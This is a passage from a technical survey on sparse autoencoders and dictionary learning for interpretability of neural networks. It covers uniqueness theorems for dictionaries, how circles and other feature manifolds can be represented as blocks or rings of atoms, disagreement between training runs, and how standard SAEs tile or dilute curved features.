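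The advantage did not last at larger sizes. With 5,000 features and ten active, only 3 per cent of the TopK encoder's choices were correct. The ReLU encoder switched on about 120 features, of which fewer than 1 per cent were correct. The alternating method also failed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 between its atoms and the true directions. The paper reports in one paragraph that the TopK dictionary declined in the same way, but a figure caption puts its similarity above 0.9 at every size. It is therefore unclear how much of TopK's failure at larger sizes came from the dictionary.

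With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised the alternating method's score from about 0.5 to 0.98, but ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples.

A more flexible encoder also failed on a combination held out of training. In a small test with three features in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer of 256 units gave nearly perfect recovery on combinations seen in training, but the encoder assigned every activation from the held-out pair to one of the training pairs. Once the dictionary is fixed, FISTA has no bias toward training combinations, because it solves for each activation separately.

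The true code for real activations is unknown, so Barin Pacela and colleagues could compare the recovered codes only by how useful they were for classifying text. On layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, codes from the alternating method gave an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent. Codes from a TopK autoencoder gave 94.6 per cent, and a linear probe on the raw activations gave 95.6 per cent.

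Such scores are weak evidence about recovery. In the artificial data with 10,000 features, a linear readout trained on the true values produced estimates whose correlation with those values averaged only 0.07 across all features. For the one feature used in the classification task, it still correctly ranked inputs above and below the cut-off about 93 per cent of the time.

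## Learning the features themselves from activations

A learned dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be wrong, because a different dictionary may reconstruct them just as well. Features are identifiable if the activations determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues argue from compressed sensing that sparse coding can recover a network's features up to their order (*From superposition to sparse codes*, 2025). But compressed sensing assumes the dictionary is known, so recovering features with an unknown dictionary requires separate theorems.

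### Uniqueness theorems for directions

Suppose each of N noiseless activations is a weighted sum of at most k of the G unknown columns of a dictionary D. Reordering the columns always preserves D's fit to the activations, and so does multiplying a column by a nonzero number while dividing its weights by the same number. The theorems give conditions under which every dictionary that fits all N activations with k-sparse codes differs from D only in these ways.

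Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved an early theorem of this kind. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, list its assumptions. Neither dictionary may map two different k-sparse codes to the same data point. Every code has exactly k nonzero entries, and every possible support occurs at least k + 1 times. Any k + 1 codes must span k dimensions if they have the same support, and k + 1 dimensions if they have different supports.

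Some of these assumptions concern the rival, which could be any dictionary. Hillar and Sommer removed them, so only the true dictionary has to be free of collisions. Their proof compares the subspaces spanned by the two dictionaries' atoms. All activations with a given support S lie in the k-dimensional span of its atoms. If enough activations share S, at least k of them also share one support S′ in the rival's codes, because the rival has only finitely many supports. Those k activations span the subspace of S, so the rival's atoms for S′ must span it too. If two supports have only feature i in common, their subspaces meet in the line through wᵢ. The hard step is showing that the rival has an atom on each such line.

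*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy activations. If both dictionaries fit closely enough, their matched atoms differ by at most a constant times the noise. The table gives the number of activations each theorem requires, where C(G, k) is the number of possible supports.

| Theorem | Sufficient number of activations | For G = 6, k = 2 |
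|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | (k + 1) · C(G, k) | 45 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | (k + 1) · C(G, k) | 45 |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for all dictionaries | k · C(G, k)² | 450 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | G(k − 1) · C(G, k) + G | 96 |

With 32,768 features and 64 active, even the smallest of these counts is about 5 × 10²⁰¹. The counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown they are necessary. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that their argument usually succeeded with a small fraction of the number that guarantees success. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* proves that at most a cubic number of activations is enough in certain cases, but only for complete dictionaries, which have no superposition.

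### Which supports have to occur

Garfinkle and Hillar also showed that most supports need not appear in the data. It is enough to have a set of supports in which each feature occurs the same number of times and the supports containing any given feature have no other feature in common. They call the second condition the singleton intersection property.

For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and the supports are the ten rows and ten columns, each feature is the only one that its row and column share. These 20 supports therefore suffice, out of about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten features. The number of activations per support remains large, because the rival could still use any support.

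An investigator seldom knows G, so the learned dictionary may have too many atoms. If each feature occurs in ρ of the supports and the dictionary has c atoms, the theorem guarantees that it contains at least

G − (ρ − 1)(c − G)

of the true directions. In the grid, ρ = 2, so a dictionary with 110 atoms contains at least 90 of the 100 directions. With 200 atoms, the guarantee covers none.

The true dictionary may even have collisions, as long as the atoms in any two observed supports, taken together, are linearly independent. Garfinkle and Hillar take five perpendicular directions and add a sixth equal to the sum of the first, third and fifth. With two active features, some codes collide, since the sixth direction minus the fifth equals the first plus the third. But if the six features are arranged in a loop and only neighbouring pairs occur, no two observed supports together contain all four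 dependent directions (the first, third, fifth and sixth), so the theorem still guarantees that the directions can be learned.

The singleton intersection property fails when one feature never occurs without another. Suppose "dog" (feature 1) is active only when "animal" (feature 2) is. For any number t,

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = f₁(w₁ + t w₂) + (f₂ − t f₁)w₂

so w₁ + t w₂ fits as well as w₁, with no more active atoms. If both features have value 1 whenever a dog is present, setting t = 1 removes the animal atom from those inputs. The sparsest code then uses one merged atom for "dog and animal", although the network has two features.

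### Ambiguities of blocks and manifolds

For a flat feature with b > 1, no amount of data can determine the individual atoms. If R is any invertible b × b matrix, then

Dᵢzᵢ = (DᵢR)(R⁻¹zᵢ)

so DᵢR fits as well as Dᵢ. When the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors, R can be any rotation. An atom for the cosine of an angle and another for its sine are therefore no more real than the same two atoms turned by 30 degrees.

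We can hope to learn at most each block's subspace, and we may be able to do so by adapting the argument for directions. If the dictionary has no collisions and two supports share only block i, their subspaces intersect in exactly block i's subspace.

If two blocks are always active together, the data never contain such a pair of supports. We observe only the sum of their contributions, which lies in a 2b-dimensional space, and any split of that space into two linearly independent b-dimensional subspaces fits the data exactly. Assumptions about how the values are distributed can sometimes identify the correct split. For example, if the contributions are points on two circles with independent, uniformly distributed angles, only the original two planes give statistically independent contributions. If the values are Gaussian, many splits give independent contributions, so independence does not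 identify the original one.

When the same angle drives both circles, they merge completely. Let u₁ and u₂ span the first plane and v₁ and v₂ the second. The sum is

cos θ (u₁ + v₁) + sin θ (u₂ + v₂)

which traces a closed curve in one plane. The activations then provide no trace of a second feature.

A curved feature also lacks a preferred coordinate, because any smooth relabelling of its points leaves the manifold unchanged. Distance along the feature is a natural coordinate for a curve, but its starting point and direction are arbitrary. Surfaces usually have no such natural coordinate.

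If two manifolds always occur together, we can also add a constant vector a to every point of one and subtract it from every point of the other without changing any activations. Such shifts can be possible even when no two features always occur together. For example, if every input activates exactly one of several topic features and exactly one of several position features, we can shift all the topic manifolds by a and all the position manifolds by −a. In general, offsets aᵢ leave the activations unchanged if they sum to zero over every support that occurs.

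Preferring small spans rules out some of these offsets. For example, if two circles are centred at the origin and their planes meet only there, any nonzero offset moves at least one circle out of its plane, raising the dimension of its span from two to three. This is a reason to prefer the centred description, but the activations fit the other descriptions equally well.

### A circle as one block or as a ring of directions

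The circle of radius 1 is the clearest example of different kinds of features explaining the same activations. As a block with b = 2, it needs two perpendicular atoms with signed weights cos θ and sin θ.

It can also be a ring of n separate directions, for any n ≥ 3. Space the directions evenly, at angles that are multiples of Δ = 360°/n. A point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions, at some angle φ past the first. Give those two directions the weights

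sin(Δ − φ) / sin Δ and sin φ / sin Δ

and every other direction the weight zero. Both weights are non-negative, because φ lies between 0 and Δ, and Δ is less than 180 degrees. To check the sum, measure its components along the first direction and perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component is sin φ. The component along the first direction is

[sin(Δ − φ) + sin φ cos Δ] / sin Δ = cos φ

so the sum is the required point. With eight directions, for instance, the point at 15 degrees is 0.71 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.37 times the direction at 45 degrees.

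The block and the ring both reconstruct every point exactly with two active numbers. The ring also fits every point in the plane, because its two weights scale with the strength of the feature. Reconstruction error and the number of active atoms therefore cannot distinguish one two-dimensional feature from n one-dimensional features.

The uniqueness theorems do not resolve this, because neither description meets their conditions. In the block, the two atoms are always active together. In the ring, any three atoms lie in a plane and so are linearly dependent, but the theorems require the atoms of any two observed supports to be independent.

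A penalty on the sum of absolute weights favours the ring once it has more than four atoms. For points spread evenly around the circle, the average sum is 1.27 for two signed perpendicular atoms. It is 1.65 for a ring of three, 1.27 for a ring of four, 1.05 for a ring of eight and 1.01 for a ring of sixteen. The penalty keeps falling as atoms are added, so it favours using as many as the dictionary has available. The group lasso's penalty is exactly 1 for the circle, so it favours the block.

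### Evidence that could decide between them

A code length that includes both the stored atoms and the choice of active pair would be shorter for the block, which needs only two atoms and no choice of pair.

Support statistics provide another clue, because each atom in a ring fires only with its two neighbours, so the pairs that fire together form a loop. Separate features for each month would produce a similar pattern, since neighbouring months tend to appear in the same text, as Prieto and colleagues found. The weights help more in telling the two cases apart. On a circle of fixed radius, one weight rises as its neighbour's falls, whereas two months mentioned together can both be present at full strength. If activations instead cluster along the atoms, with hardly any in between, separate spokes of the kind Gupta and colleagues propose for weekdays explain them better than a continuous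 circle.

Interventions such as steering can add information that activations lack, because they show how the network responds to points that seldom occur. In the weekday experiments, however, the results differed between layers. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical example by Liu, who recovers the directions in a sum of functions that each vary along a single direction of the input. Liu's method relies on choosing the inputs and observing the noisy outputs, but an investigator who only collects activations cannot choose the inputs.

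### What the autoencoder objective selects

The uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries that already satisfy a strict sparsity limit. An SAE instead minimises a training loss, which may have minima other than the true features.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed an SAE without biases that uses the same matrix in its encoder and decoder. The features are single directions with independent, non-negative values, each zero with probability S. The loss is the reconstruction error alone. Their theorem is that the true directions minimise this loss when they overlap and form opposite pairs or polygons.

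An SAE with the true feature directions can still return the wrong code. In one example, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, and feature 1 is perpendicular to both. The true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), but the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes feature 1 look stronger than feature 2. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. The returned code reconstructs the activation exactly and is sparser than the true one. Because the two codes collide, a perfect search for the sparsest code would make the same mistake.

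Their example of feature vanishing uses the three colour directions. The true values are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Here too, a sparser code produces the same activation: subtracting 0.3 from every true value gives (0.4, 0.2, 0). The collision between these two codes makes the true one unrecoverable. The SAE doesn't find the sparser code either, because of the amortisation gap, which leaves a reconstruction error of length 0.17.

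Both problems disappear as S approaches 1, because two features are then rarely active together. Cui and colleagues state that in this limit the true directions are the unique optimum up to order, if the SAE has exactly as many latents (code entries) as features and no two directions have a positive inner product.

With ReLU encoders, that uniqueness claim needs a further condition. For example, four atoms u, −u, v and −v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, can reconstruct every point in their plane exactly. The encoder splits each of the point's coordinates into its positive and negative parts, and the decoder recombines them. If the true features are four such directions, rotating all four atoms within the plane by any angle also gives zero error, so the optimum is not unique.

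The same four atoms show a problem with the broader theorem, which allows more latents than features. If the SAE uses the three colour directions as atoms, it has some reconstruction error whenever two colours are active. It has no error with four atoms at right angles, so the true directions are not optimal once a fourth latent is available.

Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions where more features overlap. This may help training reach a better optimum, but it cannot restore information lost in a collision.

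Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to have different weights. When features are extremely sparse, the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the errors for each feature on its own. The leading term vanishes exactly when

wᵢ = D′σ(Wwᵢ) for every feature i

where W is the encoder, σ its nonlinearity and D′ the learned dictionary. This condition requires each feature to be reconstructed, not to have its own atom. A ReLU autoencoder with 2d latents can satisfy it for any features at all, with one positive and one negative atom for each neuron. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that takes 8,192 atoms. The solution is useless for interpretation, and typically about half of its latents are active at once. A tight limit on active latents would exclude it, but would still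 allow the ring and the block.

Training can also stop at suboptimal solutions. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two latents, where only the latent with the stronger response can fire. Suppose the first latent responds more strongly to both features. The second then never fires, and the best atom for the first is a weighted average of the two feature directions. If the features are perpendicular, equally common and produce equal responses, this atom is (w₁ + w₂)/2. Small changes to the encoder don't change which latent responds more strongly, so gradient descent cannot activate the second. Tang and colleagues prove that such minima also exist in larger dictionaries, including ones with more latents than features. They use this to explain why practitioners find dead latents and why restarting them helps. Which minimum a run reaches depends on its initialization.

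Shi and colleagues cite positive results by Chen and colleagues, who give guarantees for a variant of the SAE under explicit assumptions about how features generate activations. Applying these guarantees to a language model requires showing that its activations fit those assumptions closely enough.

### Disagreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can test whether two SAEs trained from different random seeds agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability in terms of this agreement, requiring two independent runs on unlimited data to give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and signs of the atoms.

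Agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms span the same plane, so any encoder that uses one pair can switch to the other without changing any reconstruction. This proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

For well-behaved dictionaries, they prove that two SAEs must nearly agree under the following main conditions:

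- The reconstruction error is small on every input.
- For any two inputs, the atoms active on either one satisfy the restricted isometry inequalities with a constant δ below 1.
- Every atom is the only one shared by some pair of observed supports, and no two atoms always fire together.
- On each support, the codes fill a region of positive volume, so the K active values vary in K independent ways.

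The last condition corrects the original diversity assumption, which Nelson and colleagues found too weak while formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean. The corrected condition would fail if a K-atom code represented fewer than K degrees of freedom. They regard this case as pathological, but it is ordinary for curved features. A circle of fixed radius, for example, has one degree of freedom, and both the block and the ring use two atoms for it.

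Letting the radius vary would satisfy that condition, but the others would still rule out a circle. Two perpendicular atoms with signed weights are always active together. In a ring of atoms, two neighbouring supports together contain three atoms in one plane, so no δ below 1 exists. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee agreement on a dictionary that represents a circle exactly in either of these ways.

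Current SAEs are also far from meeting the error condition. With activations of length 1 and 40 active atoms, as in the experiments, the theorem requires an error below about 0.007 on every input, even if the atoms are perpendicular. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38.

Their measurements also don't establish the isometry condition. They average the squared deviation from 1 over the eigenvalues that describe how the atoms overlap. For a set of 80 atoms, one exact linear dependence adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to this average. The lowest value they report for the language model is 0.114, which is high enough to allow several dependences.

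Their experiments are informative regardless of the theorem. They trained several SAEs from different seeds, each with 4,096 atoms, on layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2-Base, which both have 768-dimensional activations. They then matched the atoms of two runs and measured the average cosine between matched atoms and the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

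| SAE | Pythia error | Pythia cosine | Pythia overlap | DINOv2 error | DINOv2 cosine | DINOv2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| TopK with signed values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Signed, with a penalty on overlapping atoms | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

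An overlap of 0.40 means two standard runs share about 23 of their 40 active atoms on a typical Pythia input. With signed values, they share about 31. The five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error on both models, but its runs agree least with each other, so low reconstruction error is a poor indicator of identifiability.

The results on artificial data were much better. When the true directions were random, the five-step version achieved an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for the standard SAE. This comparison puts the standard SAE at a disadvantage because the artificial features take both signs. An SAE restricted to non-negative values would need two atoms per feature, but the standard SAE had only as many atoms as there were features.

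Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes most of the remaining disagreement on real activations, and add that the dictionaries may be too small. Curved features could also contribute. Suppose two runs each represent a circle by a ring of eight atoms, with one ring rotated half a step from the other. Both reconstruct the circle perfectly. The matched atoms have a cosine of 0.92, but their active sets overlap by only two thirds on average. The experiments do not separate this possible cause from the other two.

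Different runs can also agree on the wrong features. In the example of dogs and animals, the merged atom gives the sparsest code, so every run that finds the sparsest code will learn that atom.

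## How standard sparse autoencoders represent a curved feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent a circle with atoms that span its plane or with a ring of atoms that each cover an arc, and the activations alone give no reason to prefer either. Bhalla and colleagues studied which of these representations SAEs learn, using a theorem, artificial data and activations from Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama they found a mixture, in which many partly redundant atoms together represent each manifold.

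### Capture, shattering and dilution

In subspace capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the manifold and fires at every point on it. The group has no more atoms than the manifold's span dimension b, so two atoms capture a circle and three capture a helix. The SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if this group alone reconstructs every point to within ε.

In tiling, each atom responds to only part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the sets of active atoms at different places barely overlap, and moving along the manifold switches one atom off and the next one on. The number of atoms depends on the size of the manifold instead of on b. In dilution, several atoms fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually, so neighbouring points share most of their active atoms. The total number of atoms is much larger than b, often by a factor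 of ten.

All three can give a low reconstruction error, but under tiling an investigator who looks at a single atom sees only a fragment of the feature. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company's plain-language account of its work, uses temperature as an example. One atom, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at the low end of the scale, and another, about extreme heat, fires at the high end.

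That example may be less fragmented than it looks. Most SAEs allow only non-negative weights, so even a straight line through the origin needs two atoms, one for each direction. For the same reason, two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of their plane. A circle centred on the origin therefore needs at least three atoms, or four if they come in opposite pairs. A bias could shift the circle into the reachable quarter, but both atoms would then also fire on inputs without the feature. A standard SAE can therefore use up to 2b atoms and still capture the feature, although the formal definition allows only b.

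### The capture theorem

Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of b dimensions, after subtracting a constant offset, and some b atoms of the dictionary span that space. Bhalla and colleagues prove that these atoms capture the manifold if the coherence of the dictionary satisfies

μ < 1/(2b − 1)

and the reconstruction error is small at every point. The capture error is then at most a constant times the reconstruction error. This is the earlier coherence condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ), with b active atoms in place of k. It requires a coherence below 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a helix or sphere, and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions.

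The proof compares a point's exact code on the b spanning atoms with the code the SAE returns for it. Both give nearly the same activation. Low coherence then limits the total weight the SAE's code can place on other atoms, so removing those atoms changes the reconstruction only slightly.

This step does not work for every code. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions has nonzero codes whose weighted atoms sum to zero, and adding one of them to the SAE's code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues therefore assume an idealised SAE that keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. An ordinary encoder may return a different code.

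The theorem also treats one manifold on its own. If four circles are active together, the search has to find eight atoms, and the same coherence guarantee requires μ < 1/15.

A more basic limit is that the coherence condition excludes tiling by assumption. Any three atoms in a plane include two whose inner product is at least 1/2 in absolute value, which exceeds the 1/3 allowed for a circle. A dictionary with a ring of atoms in the circle's plane therefore never meets the condition, and neither does one with a pair of opposite atoms. The theorem shows that a good enough search will use a compact basis if the dictionary contains one and no close alternatives, but not that training produces such a dictionary.

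### The cost of tiling

Suppose only one atom may be active for a circle. With n evenly spaced atoms, the worst point lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/n from each. The best multiple of either atom misses that point by

sin(π/n)

times the circle's radius. An error of 10 per cent requires 32 atoms, and 1 per cent requires about 314. If two atoms may be active, the error can be zero with a ring of only three.

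The cost can rise much faster in higher dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature whose contribution has length 1 and of which at most m atoms may be active, where m < b. To rebuild every point to within ε, a dictionary needs at least a constant times

(1/ε)^((b − m)/m)

atoms. For b = 6 and a 1 per cent error, leaving out the constant, this is 10¹⁰ atoms when m = 1, 10,000 when m = 2 and 100 when m = 3. Once six signed atoms may be active, a basis of six is enough and the error is zero.

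The bound assumes that the feature fills some patch of directions in its span, as a circle or a sphere does. It does not apply to a curve through six dimensions, such as the character-count curve. On such a curve, each atom covers a short arc however many dimensions the curve spans, so the number of atoms grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

All features share the SAE's sparsity limit K, so a feature may get fewer atoms than it needs for a basis. If K = 64 and 40 circles are active, each gets 1.6 atoms on average. To test the effect of a tight limit, Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on artificial activations in 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features, drawn from 256 that filled subspaces of up to 16 dimensions. They then counted the atoms that supplied 90 per cent of each feature's reconstruction.

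| Span dimension b | Atoms per feature, K = 64 | Atoms per feature, K = 32 | Variance explained, K = 64 | Variance explained, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

With K = 64, the counts were close to 2b, as expected from a basis of opposite pairs. With K = 32, the largest features spread over hundreds of atoms, and the SAE still explained less than half of their variance. The smaller features hardly changed, so a tight limit can cause tiling in some features while leaving others compact.

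A penalty on the sum of absolute weights encourages tiling even without a limit on active atoms. The earlier comparison of rings and blocks showed this for exact reconstructions of a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a more general version, in which the SAE may accept some reconstruction error to get smaller weights. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is not too large, adding any new direction within the feature's span to a perpendicular basis strictly lowers the best achievable loss.

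For example, take the point at 45 degrees on a unit circle and the lasso loss with λ = 0.1. Two perpendicular atoms would need weights of 0.707 each to reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty shrinks them to 0.607, and the loss is 0.131. A third atom at 45 degrees can replace both, with a weight of 0.9, and reduces the loss to 0.095. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so the theorem does not apply to them.

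### Dictionaries of points

A tiling atom marks a location on the manifold, so the atoms could be points, or landmarks, instead of directions. Each reconstruction is then a weighted average of a few landmarks, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This works well for a single manifold. If the landmarks lie close to the manifold and cover it densely enough, a graph that links nearby landmarks can even recover its topology, such as the hole in a circle.

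Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks fail to separate manifolds that are added together. Let M₁ and M₂ lie in perpendicular subspaces, and suppose every point of M₂ has length at least δ. If the landmarks cover the sums m₁ + m₂ to within ε, then every landmark is at least δ − ε away from M₁.

The proof uses only the component of each landmark in the subspace of M₂. Each landmark is within ε of some sum m₁ + m₂, so this component has length at least δ − ε. Points of M₁ have no component in that subspace, so every landmark is at least δ − ε away from every point of M₁.

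For two unit circles in perpendicular planes, for example, an accurate landmark is about one unit from each circle. It represents a pair of angles, not either angle separately. Covering each circle with 100 positions would take 200 landmarks if they could be combined freely, but covering every pair of positions takes 10,000.

Placing landmarks on the separate circles would not solve the problem. The weights must sum to one, so averaging m₁ and m₂ gives only half of m₁ + m₂. A dictionary would need a separate set of weights for each manifold, with each set summing to one, and would then add the resulting points. Bhalla and colleagues leave such designs to future work and restrict their main analysis to directions, whose contributions add without this constraint.

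### A test with known manifolds

To find out which regime training reaches, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They centred every shape, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate.

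They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, using nine values of K from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the n atoms whose directions best explained its true contributions, deleted all other atoms from the codes, and measured how much of the contributions' variance the remaining atoms reconstructed. A score near 1 at n = b indicates capture. This measure is demanding because it uses the weights the SAE returned while other manifolds were also active.

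The SAEs captured the manifolds best at intermediate sparsity. As K increased, they moved from tiling to capture to dilution. At low K, the manifolds shared atoms. At K of about 8 to 16, the atoms formed clean groups that matched the manifolds. At higher K, these groups broke up because the SAEs used more atoms for each manifold than it needed.

Counting dimensions helps to explain the middle of this range. The eight manifold types have an average span dimension of 2.6, so four active manifolds span about 10.5 dimensions. With K = 3 or 4, the SAE has at most about one active atom per manifold, which is too few to form a basis. With K = 25, it must activate more than twice as many atoms as a basis needs, and the extra atoms end up describing parts of the same manifolds.

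The test is easier than a language model in one respect. The span dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to 126, slightly fewer than the 128 available, so there is no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' criterion. The randomly oriented subspaces do overlap, but they are almost surely linearly independent, and with so little noise a single matrix could recover nearly every shape's contribution. When the SAEs failed to capture a manifold here, the activations still contained all the information needed to capture it.

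An investigator also cannot tune K in this way for a language model, because features span subspaces of different dimensions and the number of active features varies between inputs. The best K for one input or feature may cause tiling or dilution for another.

### The test on Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five designs: 

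- a standard SAE with a penalty on the sum of weights;
- JumpReLU, which sets weights below a learned threshold to zero;
- TopK;
- BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active atoms only on average over a batch;
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and K was 64, 128 or 256 except in the standard design. The main analysis included only the 16 of the 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the activations' variance.

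They applied the same measure to the manifolds in their catalogue, such as weekdays, years and colours. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the variance explained rose as they allowed more atoms and levelled off only well beyond the manifolds' span dimensions. This was more than 2b atoms, the most that non-negative weights should require. With few atoms, the reconstruction roughly approximated the manifold with flat pieces, and each further atom improved the fit in a local region.

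Individual atoms responded to limited ranges of a concept. Their responses rose and fell smoothly, and the ranges overlapped considerably. Bhalla and colleagues compare these responses to the tuning curves of neurons, which can represent a position or an angle as a population even though no single cell does. This pattern fits neither a compact group of atoms nor a set of separate tiles, so they conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

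Similar fragmentation appears in a published SAE for Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 of its atoms that respond to names of months, and the 12 most important supplied only 28 per cent of the total activation.

The Llama result is weaker evidence than the artificial test, because nobody knows the true contribution of each feature in Llama. The weekday sentences, for example, also mention different times of day, so some of the extra atoms may represent the time or other properties of the sentences. An average over nine kinds of concept could also hide a few that the SAEs capture well.

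Some apparent tiles may also be correct features. On the days manifold, the SAEs had atoms selective for each weekday. If Gupta and colleagues are right that weekdays are seven separate spokes, there is no continuous circle to fragment, and one atom per day is the natural description. On the years manifold, most SAEs learned atoms that fire on years ten apart, along with others for the decade. An atom for the last digit fires at points spread along the helix rather than on one local stretch, which suggests that the model represents digits as well as, or instead of, a single continuous date.

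Comparisons between SAEs support the view that the atoms preserve the geometry as a group. Bhalla and colleagues matched the atoms of different SAEs and found that their directions agreed only weakly, but the codes agreed strongly when compared only at points on a given manifold. Different dictionaries can therefore give a manifold similar coordinates using quite different atoms, which may explain some of the disagreement between training runs that Nelson and colleagues measured.

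### Grouping atoms after training

If many atoms share a manifold, an investigator may be able to find the manifold by finding the group. Similar directions are a poor guide, since the atoms of a basis can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which atoms fire together. They record each atom a as sₐ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, in which a firing pattern s has probability proportional to

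exp(Σ J_ab sₐs_b + Σ hₐsₐ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The field hₐ accounts for how often atom a fires overall. The coupling J_ab measures the remaining dependence between a and b once the states of all other atoms are known. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

Coupling has an advantage over ordinary correlation. If two atoms are correlated only because each tends to fire with a third, the coupling between them is zero. Julian Besag proved that, in this model, zero coupling is equivalent to independence given all the other atoms. His theorem requires every firing pattern to have a positive probability, but a TopK code breaks this condition because exactly K atoms fire on every input.

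The three regimes should leave different couplings:

| Regime | Number of atoms | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about b | mostly positive |
| Shattering | far more than b | mostly negative |
| Dilution | far more than b | mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues summarise the couplings by averaging their signs over all pairs in the group. Suppose eight atoms represent a circle, with positive couplings between neighbours and negative couplings between all other pairs. Eight of the 28 pairs are positive, so the average is −0.43. Whether this counts as shattering or dilution depends on the threshold, which is partly a matter of convention.

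They form the groups by applying a standard community-detection algorithm to the absolute values of the couplings, so both attraction and exclusion count as links. They then check whether the codes within each group vary along only a few dimensions, as expected if the atoms describe a single manifold.

They compared five measures of similarity between atoms, using the three best atoms each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine between atoms and the correlation between their activation strengths did not. This is a small test, since it used only nine atoms and the method has to sort 32,768.

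On a BatchTopK SAE of that size, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They do not report what fraction of their known manifolds the method recovered or how many of its proposed groups were spurious.

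Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery possible but unreliable. Atoms that respond to several concepts make the statistics less clear, and the quality of the tiling limits the quality of the groups. Dilution is the hardest regime for the method, because positive and negative couplings mix and the groups have no clear boundary. Separate features can also depend on each other directly. Atoms for December and Christmas might have a strong positive coupling although neither is part of a curve, and the Ising model cannot distinguish them from two atoms that share a manifold.

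In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the earlier finding as showing that the geometry is fragmented rather than lost. They propose learning blocks during training so that no regrouping is needed.

### Competition between common and rare features

Tiling uses up atoms that could represent other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how an SAE with c atoms should divide them, adapting a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each atom serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features,

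p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = c

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of atoms it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss when it is active.

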